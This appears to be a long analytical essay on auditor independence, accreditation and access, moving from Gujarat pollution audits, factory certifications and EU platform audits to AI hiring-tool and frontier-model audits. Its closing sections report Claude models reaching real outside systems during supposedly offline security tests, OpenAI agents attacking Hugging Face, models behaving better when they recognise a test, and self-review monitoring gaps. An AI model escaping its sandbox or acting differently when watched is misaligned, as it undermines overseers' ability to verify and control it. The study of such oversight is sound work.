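An auditor of a hiring tool faces much the same temptation as an auditor of a dye works. Re-checking the hiring tool would be easier in one respect. A chimney's emissions can change from day to day, but a second firm can run the same version of the tool on the same records and should get the same impact ratio. The vendor would need to keep a copy of the version the auditor tested, because re-checking an updated tool would prove little about the original audit.

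A low price could also be a warning sign. An experienced auditor can estimate how long it takes to clean a vendor's data and run the tests. If a rival offers the audit for less than the cost of that time, it is probably skipping some of the work.

Frontier models are a harder case. Two honest experts could disagree about whether a lab's safeguards are adequate, so a re-check might not show which is wrong. It could still catch an auditor that invented an interview or reported tests it never ran. Random assignment would also be harder, because very few organisations can test a model for dangerous biological knowledge. The Gujarat experiment could draw on 42 audit firms in its first year, all certified for the same routine measurements.

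The Gujarat regulator could also punish plants that broke the rules. In the year before the experiment, about 10% of the plants in the sample had lost their water or electricity at least once as a result. Honest AI audits would probably change companies' behaviour less where the law imposes no penalty for a bad result, as in New York City.

### Who pays for factory inspections

Big clothing, toy and electronics brands often require their suppliers to pass audits of working conditions. These audits can fail badly. In 2012, auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met a respected labour standard. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped behind locked emergency exits and barred windows.

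*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one large audit company between 2004 and 2009. Auditors recorded 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid for the audit than when the brand paid, which lowers an average of 6.5 violations to 5.9. They recorded 4% fewer when someone on the team had audited that factory before.

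These were not randomized experiments, so other differences between the audits could explain part of the gap. But Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factory and accounted for factories' tendency to improve from one audit to the next. Managers at the audit company also told the researchers that a factory's record did not determine who paid.

The 8% difference can't be compared directly with the larger figure for false reports in Gujarat, because nobody re-checked the supply-chain audits. The supply-chain study shows that auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid than when the brand did, but not how many they missed when the brand paid.

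Payment was only one influence on how many violations auditors found. Teams with more training in audit skills found more, but teams with graduate degrees didn't clearly do so, and all-male teams found fewer than all-female or mixed ones. A financially independent auditor can therefore still miss many violations. In *Monitoring the Monitors* (2014), a summary of the research published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the researchers argue that the findings support both changing auditors regularly and the view that organisations shouldn't pay their own auditors.

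The supermarket could commission the audit of the hiring tool, much as many brands commission audits of their suppliers. Before buying the tool, it would have good reason to want an honest report. Afterwards, a bad result could expose it to lawsuits from rejected applicants, so it might want a clean report as much as the vendor does. The best time for a customer to pay for an audit is therefore before it signs the contract.

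### Early disputes about paid AI audits

No comparable experiment on AI audits exists. For years the debate was mainly about two hiring-tool companies, HireVue and pymetrics, which paid for audits that caused arguments in 2020 and 2021.

The HireVue audit had a narrow scope and confidential results, so it would have been of limited use to applicants even if it was entirely accurate. The academics whom pymetrics paid did much more and published their methods.

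Readers have more reason to trust the pymetrics audit, although many critics treated both cases as examples of the same conflict of interest. Being paid gave the pymetrics auditors a motive to be lenient, but because the audit was published, other experts had a chance to notice if they had been. Neither dispute established that an auditor had reported anything false. Checking would have required repeating the tests with the same access, and HireVue's auditor hadn't run any independent tests to repeat.

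### Platform audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act has produced a much larger set of commissioned audits. According to EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act*, each platform chooses and pays its auditor and must also verify the auditor's capabilities and independence. The company that creates a conflict of interest by paying the auditor is therefore also the first to check for conflicts.

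Terzis and colleagues explain that under the Act, an auditor is not independent if it sells the platform services related to the matters under audit, such as consultancy, software, training or content moderation. Unrelated work is allowed. The auditor can also subcontract technical work to smaller firms, and it isn't clear how this affects their independence. A specialist that depends on one of the big accounting firms for work has a reason to please it.

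Three of those firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, did 17 of the first 19 audits, published in late 2024. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* gives the overall results, with percentages from KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026).

| Auditors' conclusion on each duty | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
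| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

In the first round, these auditors reached at least one negative conclusion in every report except Wikipedia's. The Compact article treats the better results in the second round as a measurable improvement in compliance. That may be right, but more lenient auditing would produce the same figures. KPMG also carried out some of the audits it is counting. Since the three categories add up to 100%, the table seems to leave out duties on which the auditor declined to give an opinion.

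#### What the auditors left out

Those omissions included some of the most important duties. Holznagel (2025) read most of the first reports for *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* and found that EY had given no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties, including the protection of minors and the assessment of risks to society. EY argued that the European Commission, which was investigating Facebook, might have evidence that EY had not seen. KPMG did the same for six of TikTok's duties. An industry group to which both firms belong had recommended this approach.

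The firms understandably worry about liability, since the Commission could later contradict them. But Holznagel finds nothing in the Act that lets an auditor leave a duty out of the audit because officials are investigating it. These omissions also leave the public without an audit opinion on the matters that regulators find most suspicious.

The contracts narrowed the work further. EY and Facebook's owner, Meta, agreed that EY would not give opinions on how to interpret the law, and that Meta would define the ambiguous terms. This affected what the audit could find. The Act requires large platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling the user. Campaigners complained that Facebook and Instagram didn't save this choice, so users had to keep making it. EY did not mention the problem, and Holznagel suspects this was because EY had never worked out what the law required.

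Several auditors also said they gave no assurance on the design or operation of the platforms' algorithms. This exclusion leaves out much of what a reader would need to judge whether a video feed harms teenagers.

Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, compared audits of how YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok handle advertising and recommendations. They found inconsistent methods and little technical depth. The auditors relied on techniques from financial auditing, such as reading documents and interviewing managers, which suit systems that change slowly. Solarova and colleagues recommend that auditors create simulated users and watch what the platform shows them. This can expose false explanations that an auditor would miss by only reading them. In earlier research they cite, TikTok explained 34% of the videos it recommended to some test accounts with the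 words "You commented on similar videos", although those accounts had never commented on anything.

The audits were still worth having. The public learned from them that Facebook counts seven violations in a year as "frequently" posting illegal content and then blocks the user for 24 hours. Critics can now argue that this is too lenient.

#### X changes its auditor

The social network X hired FTI Consulting for its first audit. FTI gave opinions, some of them negative, on duties that the Commission was investigating. It found, for example, that X had not properly assessed how its content recommendations and advertising contributed to risks. No other platform received a negative opinion on its duties to assess and reduce risks to society. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the investigation and uncertainty about the law.

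For the second audit, X hired BDO, a member of the industry group, and BDO gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, sees this as a sign that platforms can replace an inconvenient auditor with a more deferential one. It looks like shopping for a lenient auditor, and X had good reason to expect BDO to follow the group's advice. But the Act allows companies to change auditors, and only X knows all its reasons. Of the 19 platforms with two rounds of reports, only X and the shopping site AliExpress changed auditors.

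The newest reports include a counterexample. The pornography site Pornhub refused to introduce age verification across its whole site, arguing that it would push people to less safe alternatives. Its auditor, FTI, rejected that argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, as Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*. An auditor can evidently criticise a client on an important matter and still be rehired.

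FTI's record suggests that payment alone doesn't explain everything that is wrong with these audits. X and Pornhub paid FTI just as Facebook paid EY, yet FTI was much blunter, though X may also have complied less to begin with. The cautious audits could have other causes, including vague law, fear of lawsuits and accountants' habits. Audits under the Digital Services Act show that commissioned audits can be shallow, but without re-checks, nobody can say how much of that shallowness is due to payment.

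### Comparing the remedies

*Frontier AI Auditing* calls for standard contract terms that make it harder for companies to shop around for auditors. It also recommends cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. The evidence for these and other remedies varies a lot.

| Remedy | Who bears the cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
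| A regulator assigns the auditor | Taxpayers fund the administration; companies lose their choice | Strong in Gujarat, but only as part of a package |
| A common pool pays the fees | All the audited companies, if they pay a levy | The same package |
| Random re-checks | Whoever funds the pool | The same package |
| Rotation | Companies, which must explain their systems to new people | Fewer violations reported by returning factory auditors, but widespread false reports in Gujarat despite a three-year limit |
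| Cooling-off periods | Auditors and company staff, who have fewer jobs to choose from | Neither the Gujarat nor the supply-chain study tested them |
| Bans on selling other services | Audit firms, which lose sales | Research that Short and colleagues cite links such sales to laxer auditing |
| Disclosure | Almost nobody | It exposed weak contracts in the EU, but may not have made the audits stricter |
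| An insurer pays | The insurer at first, then its customers through premiums | Indirect, from credit ratings |

Having a regulator assign the auditor deals with the incentive most directly, because a company can't reward an auditor it didn't choose. This approach also has the best evidence behind it. The regulator might choose badly or favour firms that share the government's enthusiasm for AI, but drawing at random from a list of qualified firms would reduce that risk. For frontier models, the list might contain only two or three firms in some specialties.

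In Gujarat the researchers raised the money for the common pool, so the experiment didn't test whether plants would accept a levy. A levy on hiring-tool vendors could rise with their revenue, since a flat fee would hurt small companies most. The leading AI labs could easily pay, but the law would have to make the payments compulsory, because a pool funded by five companies would still depend on them if they could withhold the money.

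Rotating the people on an audit team is cheap, and the supply-chain study suggests that it helps a little. Making the company change audit firms costs more and exposes a frontier lab's secrets to more outsiders. It also makes it easier for a company to get rid of a critical auditor unnoticed, because outsiders can't tell whether the company wanted the change. And if the company picks the replacement, each new firm still has a reason to seem agreeable. In the United States, three former heads of the securities regulator supported compulsory rotation for financial auditors in 2002, but Congress didn't adopt it.

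Cooling-off periods would stop an auditor from going easy on a lab in the hope of a job there. They are probably a good idea, but a strict rule would discourage some of the people the profession most needs. A young engineer may not want to spend two years at an audit firm if she then has to wait another year before working for any company she audited. Audit firms could pay her more to make up for this, but that would make audits more expensive.

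Disclosure takes so little effort that there is no good reason to omit it. Without the published contract, the public would not know that EY had agreed not to interpret the law for Meta. But disclosure does not remove the conflict of interest, and most job applicants will never read the contract. Requiring payment in advance is also easy, and a 2008 agreement between New York's attorney general and credit rating agencies did so. A client that has already paid can't withhold the fee over a bad rating, although it can still hire a different agency next time.

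An insurer has its own money at stake, so it should prefer an accurate audit to a flattering one. The nearest evidence is a study, cited by Duflo and colleagues, of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. This suggests that it matters whether the payer wants the truth. But an insurer wants the truth only about harms it might have to pay for, which leaves out the harm to most rejected job applicants.

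For hiring tools, nearly all of the Gujarat package looks practical because the calculations are routine and easy to repeat. For frontier models, a better first step might be to let companies choose auditors from an approved list, require standard contracts and pay a second auditor to re-check part of the work. Auditors would still hope to be rehired, but being lenient would be riskier for them.

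### How to find out

A state that requires bias audits could settle much of this with an experiment. It would let half of the employers choose their auditors and assign auditors to the other half at random. It would also warn some auditors in each half to expect re-checks. An independent laboratory would then recalculate a sample of impact ratios from all four groups and count how many auditors had reported ratios that were too high.

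This would separate the effects of two of the measures that Gujarat tested together. If auditors who expect re-checks are equally accurate whether or not the employer chose them, the state could let employers choose and spend its money on re-checks. If auditors chosen by employers are less accurate, the state would have a strong case for assigning them. Several states might have to take part, because even New York City's law has produced few published audits.

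The Digital Services Act covers too few platforms for a good experiment of this kind. But the Commission could hire a second auditor to repeat a random sample of the positive conclusions, with the same access as the original auditor. That would give a rough idea of how many are wrong.

With only about five frontier labs, researchers would need another approach. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal to secretly change what is being inspected and see whether the inspector reports it. A regulator could arrange for a lab to switch off a safeguard in a test copy of a model without telling the auditor. An auditor who misses the fault might be incompetent rather than biased, so the regulator would have to give the same copy to auditors the lab had chosen and to others it hadn't.

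## Does accreditation make auditors competent and honest?

Repeating an auditor's work, as the Gujarat researchers did, costs money every time. Accreditation should cost less, because the accreditor checks the audit firm only occasionally. Accredited AI auditing is too new to have much of a record, but approved auditors have long checked medical devices, clothing factories and company accounts, and each field has had a notorious audit failure.

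### The implant maker's hidden gel

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants. From October 2002 it used a gel it had not declared, according to the Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest civil court. European rules required a notified body to assess the manufacturer, and PIP's was the German firm TÜV Rheinland. TÜV Rheinland's press release *PIP breast implants* (2023) explains that the firm certified PIP's quality management system, as the rules required, and never tested an implant. PIP showed the auditors complete paperwork for the approved gel and hid all signs of the undeclared one. The fraud came to light in March 2010, and courts later convicted PIP's managers.

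According to the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021), for several years the amount of gel PIP bought from its only authorised supplier plainly did not match the number of implants it made. The court thought TÜV Rheinland could have noticed the mismatch, which should have led to surprise visits that would have exposed the fraud. It upheld provisional payments of €3,000 each to 13,456 women.

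Courts in Germany, Belgium, Italy and Spain disagreed and sided with TÜV Rheinland, with German judges rejecting claims against the firm in more than 240 decisions. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, according to *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* (Mezher, 2017). They did have to act on signs that a device might break the rules, according to *Dispositif médical non conforme* (Wery, 2017).

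TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) says the Cour de cassation overturned all or part of the appeal judgments and sent the dispute to a court in Lyon. Le Quotidien du Médecin, a newspaper for doctors, reported the same rulings as final confirmation that the certifier was liable. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a legal guide, cites French rulings from 2024 under which a certifier can be liable for failing to make unannounced inspections, or inspections that the circumstances called for.

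If the German courts are right, TÜV Rheinland followed the rules and still missed a fraud that lasted more than seven years. That is more worrying than carelessness, because a regulator can replace a careless firm, but the next one would have followed the same rules. Mezher notes that the case heavily influenced the EU's revision of its device rules, which now require an unannounced visit at least once every five years. An AI developer may release several generations of models in that time.

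### A certified factory in Karachi

Ali Enterprises, a clothing manufacturer in Karachi, Pakistan, passed a labour audit and received its certificate on 20 August 2012. Its factory burned down on 11 September, killing more than 250 people.

Social Accountability International (SAI), a non-profit, wrote SA8000, the standard behind the certificate. A related body, Social Accountability Accreditation Services (SAAS), accredited the certifiers, including the Italian firm RINA. But RINA never visited the factory, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time Line of the Ali Enterprises Case*. It subcontracted the inspection to a Pakistani firm that approved unusually many factories and that SAAS had not accredited.

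According to the Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour rights group that later brought a complaint against RINA, the audit report described one unit instead of three, omitted a wooden mezzanine on which many workers died, and recorded fire safety training that had never taken place. Survivors said they had been threatened with dismissal if they told auditors the truth about their working conditions.

RINA (2018) replied that the factory had met the standard at the time of the audit and that conditions had changed in the following two months. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Verdict Ali Enterprise factory fire ignores systemic safety failures* reports that a Karachi court found the fire was arson and convicted six people. Arson explains how the fire started, but locked exits help to explain why so many people died. Managers could have locked doors after the auditors left, but a change in conditions is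 less likely to explain why the audit report left out two of the three units. RINA has not released the report, citing legal reasons.

SAI temporarily stopped issuing new certificates in Pakistan, required unannounced safety visits there and later expanded the standard's fire safety rules. It also banned subcontracting in high-risk countries. RINA could no longer certify factories in Pakistan, but in 2019 it was still fully authorized to do so everywhere else.

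### Accounting after Enron

Arthur Andersen was one of the world's most respected accounting firms when its client Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001. Enron had overstated its profits by $1.5 billion. Raji and colleagues note that Enron paid Andersen for consulting as well as auditing, and that Andersen feared losing a lucrative client. Andersen's accountants had credentials, but the profession largely policed itself, with firms reviewing each other's work. Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, whose staff examine a selection of each firm's audits.

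Foreign auditors of US-listed companies provide a test of whether these inspections help, because the board has not been allowed to inspect all of them. One study that Raji and colleagues cite found that auditors subject to inspection produced better audits than those the board could not inspect. The comparison isn't perfect, because countries that keep American inspectors out may also have weaker courts or a less inquisitive press. But all of these auditors must register with the board, so registration alone can't explain the gap. The study is therefore better evidence for inspecting auditors than for giving them credentials.

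### Surprise, money and consequences

Advance notice can distort an inspection because people prepare for it. In a study of 205 English hospitals that Raji and colleagues cite, patients found the hospitals cleaner during inspection periods. Another study found that unannounced visits to nursing homes gave better information about the quality of care, though announced visits could be better for spotting organisational problems. Accreditors face the same difficulty when they watch a certifier at work. SAAS (2026) tells certifiers that these "witness audits" will remain "semi-announced, where feasible", and a certifier that knows when to expect an observer will presumably send its best people.

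Even a surprise visit achieves little if the auditor only reads documents. TÜV Rheinland, PIP's certifier, also audited Multifabs, a clothing factory in Bangladesh. After a one-day visit, it gave the factory the second-highest grade for health and safety. Engineers working under the Bangladesh Accord, a safety agreement between clothing brands and unions, had recently counted 63 unresolved fire, electrical and structural hazards there, and their reports were public. In July 2017 a boiler at the factory exploded and killed 13 people. The Accord's engineers did not inspect boilers, but the Clean Clothes Campaign says that TÜV Rheinland's audit covered this one, and that the auditors seem to have judged the machinery by its maintenance schedule.

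A similar agreement now covers Pakistan. Pakistan Accord's *14 Years Since the Baldia Factory Fire* (2026) reports more than 40,000 safety risks at over 450 factories since January 2023, or about 90 per factory. The agreement legally binds the brands, and workers can file complaints under it directly.

An accreditor's income can create the same conflict of interest as an auditor's. In 2019 the Clean Clothes Campaign reported that accreditation fees provided all of SAAS's revenue, and that SAI collected 3% of what certifiers earned from SA8000 audits. Expelling a large certifier would therefore cost both bodies money, which gave them a reason to be lenient with RINA but doesn't prove that they were.

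Some indirect evidence suggests that auditors' funding affects what they find. The academic Mark Anner analysed more than 800 audits by the Fair Labor Association, which gets most of its income from companies. He noted that the Worker Rights Consortium, which takes no money from companies, was six times as likely to find violations of workers' freedom to organise. Part of this gap probably arises because the consortium investigates complaints, so it goes where violations are more likely.

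Accreditors sometimes punish auditors. Amfori BSCI, a retailers' association that approves audit firms but does not run a certification scheme, cut its list of approved firms from 21 to 13 between 2015 and 2019. It also issued seven suspensions from 2017 to 2019, but did not publish the names or the reasons. A factory owner or brand could therefore have hired a suspended firm for other work without knowing about the suspension.

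Liability could make auditors more careful even if the accreditor does nothing. After the Karachi fire, the factory's main buyer, the German retailer KiK, eventually agreed to contribute $5.15 million to long-term compensation. RINA took part in mediation over a complaint brought under OECD guidelines but, according to the OECD, refused to sign the resulting settlement. The Italian government body handling the complaint could only recommend a humanitarian gesture.

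Rejected job applicants would probably find it even harder to sue an AI auditor, since many would never learn of the audit. A drawback of heavier liability is that auditors may respond by promising less, as EY did when it declined to give opinions on some of Facebook's legal duties.

### What an accreditor could check in an AI auditor

ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for firms that certify how a company manages AI. But an accreditor would have to examine an auditor's work to know whether the auditor could find problems in a hiring tool or a frontier model.

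| Check | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Reopen a past audit and recalculate its impact ratios from the original records | Mistakes and invented results |
| Compare the number of applications in the audit with the number on the vendor's invoices | Records that the vendor held back |
| Give the auditor a tool or model with a known fault | Whether the auditor can find it |
| Compare pass rates among auditors with similar clients | Firms that approve almost everyone |
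| Trace who carried out each test | Subcontractors whom nobody has accredited |

The second check is similar to comparing PIP's gel purchases with its output. If the vendor billed the supermarket for 50,000 job applications and the audit covers 30,000, the difference needs an explanation.

*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests subcontracting or forming consortia when no single organisation has all the necessary skills. This is sensible, because few firms understand both cybersecurity and biological weapons. But subcontracting could recreate the gap in the Karachi audit chain unless the accreditor also examines the subcontractors.

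The scope of a certificate also matters because companies can misstate what they do to make certification cheaper, a problem SAI warns of in its new rules for certifiers (SAI, 2026). Certifiers must now verify the scope at every audit, and a company that treats part of a closely linked process as subcontracted work must state that the certificate excludes that part. Under a similar rule, a vendor certified for its written-application software would have to say that the certificate did not cover its video interviews.

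SAI is also beginning to require certifiers to demonstrate competence in particular industries, almost 30 years after it launched the standard. AI accreditors should have a similar requirement from the start, because someone who is good at calculating impact ratios may have no idea how to test whether a model can help make a virus.

But the accreditor would need some of these scarce experts itself, and the shortage also makes the threat of expulsion less credible. Expelling one of the few teams able to test frontier models for biological risks may leave a developer unable to get the audit that the law requires. The accreditor would need milder penalties, such as fines, supervised work or a published reprimand.

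### Who might be shut out

Accreditation can also exclude people who would make good auditors. In 2019, a certifier seeking accreditation for SA8000 paid $7,500 to apply, at least $5,000 a year in royalties and $1,400 a day for each of the accreditor's auditors, whose visits averaged eight to sixteen days. With one auditor for eight days, the total was at least $23,700 before travel. A big accounting firm could easily afford this, but it might deter a tenants' association or a university research group.

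Existing firms can also benefit when an accreditor changes its rules. The accreditor SAAS stopped taking applications from new certifiers while it revised its requirements, but let those already in good standing continue (*With Immediate Effect*, 2025). The pause had a reasonable administrative purpose, but it also protected those certifiers from new competitors.

Besides money, a group of job applicants who stammer is unlikely to have the written procedures, trained staff and quality controls that accreditors tend to look for. Yet the people closest to a danger may notice it first. The Clean Clothes Campaign cites media reports that at least one Multifabs worker raised concerns about the boiler shortly before it exploded. Gender Shades tested face recognition software without needing an accreditor's permission.

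Tiered accreditation could reduce the damage, depending on what the tiers control. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes tiers based mainly on expertise. Regulators could also base them on what the auditor wants to do. Anyone could then test a public product and publish the results without a credential. An outsider who wanted applicants' records would have to show that she could keep them secure. Only those signing a legally required audit would need full accreditation, and a public fund could pay non-profits' fees.

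The safe harbour for outsiders needs similar care, because *Frontier AI Auditing* would also make it depend on established best practices. If large audit firms write those practices to suit their own budgets, a small group could lose its protection because it doesn't work the way a large firm does.

### Putting accreditation to the test

Simply comparing accredited AI auditors with unaccredited ones would be misleading, because the more careful firms may apply first. An accreditor with more applicants than it can handle could instead choose at random which to assess first. An independent laboratory would then give the same hiring tools, some with planted faults, to the firms already assessed and to those still waiting. The comparison should include every firm in the draw, even those that failed the assessment, because excluding them could make accreditation seem to improve firms when it had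 only screened out bad ones.

A second random draw could decide which accredited firms get frequent surprise inspections. If those firms made fewer errors in their ordinary audits than the others, governments would have good reason to spend more on inspectors and less on examining applications. California could try this when it starts to designate independent verification organisations, provided enough apply.

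There are too few frontier auditors for such an experiment, but their accreditor could publish each firm's results on test models with planted faults, along with every suspension and the reason for it. Developers, insurers and regulators could then judge a firm by its record, not by its accreditation alone.

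## Can auditors see enough, and trust what they see?

An auditor with an excellent record can still be wrong about a system that the company didn't let it examine properly. TÜV Rheinland, for example, saw complete paperwork for a breast implant gel that the manufacturer, PIP, wasn't using. Some AI evaluators have recently gained much deeper access to frontier developers, but the developers still influence what evaluators see and, even more, what the public sees.

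### What each kind of access can support

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an auditor needs to see more than a system's inputs and outputs. With black-box access, she can prove that a fault exists by finding one example, but showing that no serious fault exists is much harder. Suppose she puts 3,000 randomly chosen applications through the hiring tool and it misreads none of them. By a standard statistical rule, she can be 95% confident that it misreads fewer than about 1 in 1,000 applications of that kind. That assurance may be enough for a supermarket, but it is not enough for a chatbot that answers millions of questions a day, especially as somebody who wants help with a weapon won't choose questions at random.

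With white-box access, an auditor can calculate how small changes to an input would shift the output, then use those calculations to search for inputs that make the system fail, with much less guesswork. She can also train a copy of the model a little further to check whether its safety training has only hidden a dangerous ability. Casper and colleagues also recommend "outside-the-box" access to information such as training data, documentation and the company's own test results, which can help an auditor decide where to look for problems.

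| What the auditor can examine | What she can conclude | What she could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | The system fails, or passes, on the cases she tried | Rare faults and faults that need an unusual input |
| Internals | Whether targeted attacks or extra training bring out hidden faults | Faults in how people use the system |
| Training data | Whether the system learned from biased decisions, or had already seen the test questions | How the finished system behaves |
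| Documents | Whether the company has procedures and records of following them | Anything nobody wrote down |
| Staff interviews | Whether daily practice matches the documents | Anything staff don't know or are afraid to mention |

The right level of access depends on the claim being audited. To calculate an impact ratio, an auditor needs reliable selection records, and the model's weights would add very little. To check that a frontier model can't help anyone make a biological weapon, an auditor would want nearly everything in the table. Even then, nobody can read billions of weights the way a programmer reads code. Behavioural audits are also harder to interpret when a model recognises a likely test, because it may behave better than usual.

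### Protecting secrets

Casper and colleagues describe technical, physical and legal ways to limit the risk of leaks. A company can keep the weights on its own servers, run the auditor's tests there and return only the results. It can make auditors work on site with equipment it controls. It can also use contracts to set penalties for leaks and restrict whom the auditor works for next.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment.

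This arrangement protects Anthropic's secrets well, but it makes the evaluators depend on the company's machines. A company that wanted to cheat could watch which files they opened and alter others before the evaluators reached them. Evaluators could be partly protected by leaving with a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code calculated from its contents. The fingerprint would reveal almost nothing about the contents but would show whether anyone had later changed them. It wouldn't help if the company had falsified the file before the evaluators arrived.

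Secrets also have to stay out of the published report. METR has negotiated the right to tell readers whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) includes a similar statement. The report, a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it notes. Every audit law should require a statement like this, because it reveals no secrets and prevents a company from quietly removing the evidence that matters most.

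### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the models the company had on 15 July, including one it used only internally. Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, was low. It divided the argument into separate claims, such as that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is very unlikely.

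METR published its review in October. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. But they judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

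The main problem was that METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. A finding of low risk is reassuring only if someone has checked that the methods work. As models become more capable, the case that risk is low will have to rest less on their limited capabilities and more on the other evidence.

The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. To Anthropic's credit, it showed METR the unflattering examples and did not use its right to veto or redact the review. METR changed none of its conclusions during the company's checks.

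Reading a company's internal report is still a much weaker check than examining the records behind it. METR had gone further in earlier reviews. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on internal materials, written answers and interviews with staff. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey reply as a "no", which mattered because the sample was small. METR still accepted the conclusion, partly because of its own tests of the model, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

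METR got extensive non-public data for two assessments published in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold already. The second assessment examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. To avoid helping other developers, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

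The lightweight review was published without redactions, while the deeper one had most of its best evidence redacted. This is one company and one evaluator, but the pattern will probably recur, because an auditor with more access sees more that a company wants to hide. When evidence is redacted, readers have to trust METR's judgement. Its willingness to disagree with Anthropic in public is one reason to trust it, and its newer terms are another. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can no longer veto METR's publications, although it can still require some redactions.

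Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to any reliance on opaque judgement because it gives other researchers nothing to build safety standards from. Cotra also thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, since companies seldom make safety claims precise enough to confirm or refute, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. This is a strong argument for publishing more, but not for giving auditors less access in the meantime. Companies could release some redacted evidence after a delay, since many commercial secrets in AI lose their value within a year, but instructions for making a weapon should stay secret.

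### When staff talk to an evaluator

Some of the most useful evidence comes from employees, who may know which test their colleagues distrust or which warning a manager ignored. They could also lose their jobs for speaking honestly, a risk that survivors of the Karachi fire said they had faced.

A dispute at OpenAI has raised a related worry, although the facts are much less clear. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. On 9 October, OpenAI said it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details.

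The three researchers say that OpenAI put its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. All three feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

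Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak's job could have included talking to METR, and he could still have told METR something that a policy didn't allow. Outsiders can't judge this without knowing what he shared and what the policy said. The dismissals could affect later audits whoever is right, because an engineer who is unsure whether to mention an embarrassing log file to an evaluator now has a reason to ask a lawyer first, or to keep quiet.

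Companies need some limits on what employees share with auditors, because an employee could otherwise hand over a customer's private data and claim to be cooperating with the audit. Since the auditor is already bound to secrecy, the company and the auditor could agree in writing beforehand that staff may share anything relevant to the audit, with a short list of exceptions. The auditor, not the company, should choose whom to interview and should be able to interview them without a manager present. If the company later dismisses someone who took part, it should have to explain the decision to the auditor and an independent board member. The safe harbours proposed for outside researchers would not necessarily protect employees.

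### Reviewers with the same blind spots

AI companies now produce far more records than people can read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models got into real outside systems during security tests that were supposed to have no internet access. Anthropic found three of them by having an AI agent search for relevant transcripts (records of what the models did) and scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident. Staff discovered that set only while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that this scan flagged. It found nothing else as serious.

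Preparing for an outside evaluator uncovered an incident that the company's own search had missed. But Claude was reviewing the behaviour of other Claude models and might overlook the same things they did.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on three questions, instead of just calling the auditor independent or not.

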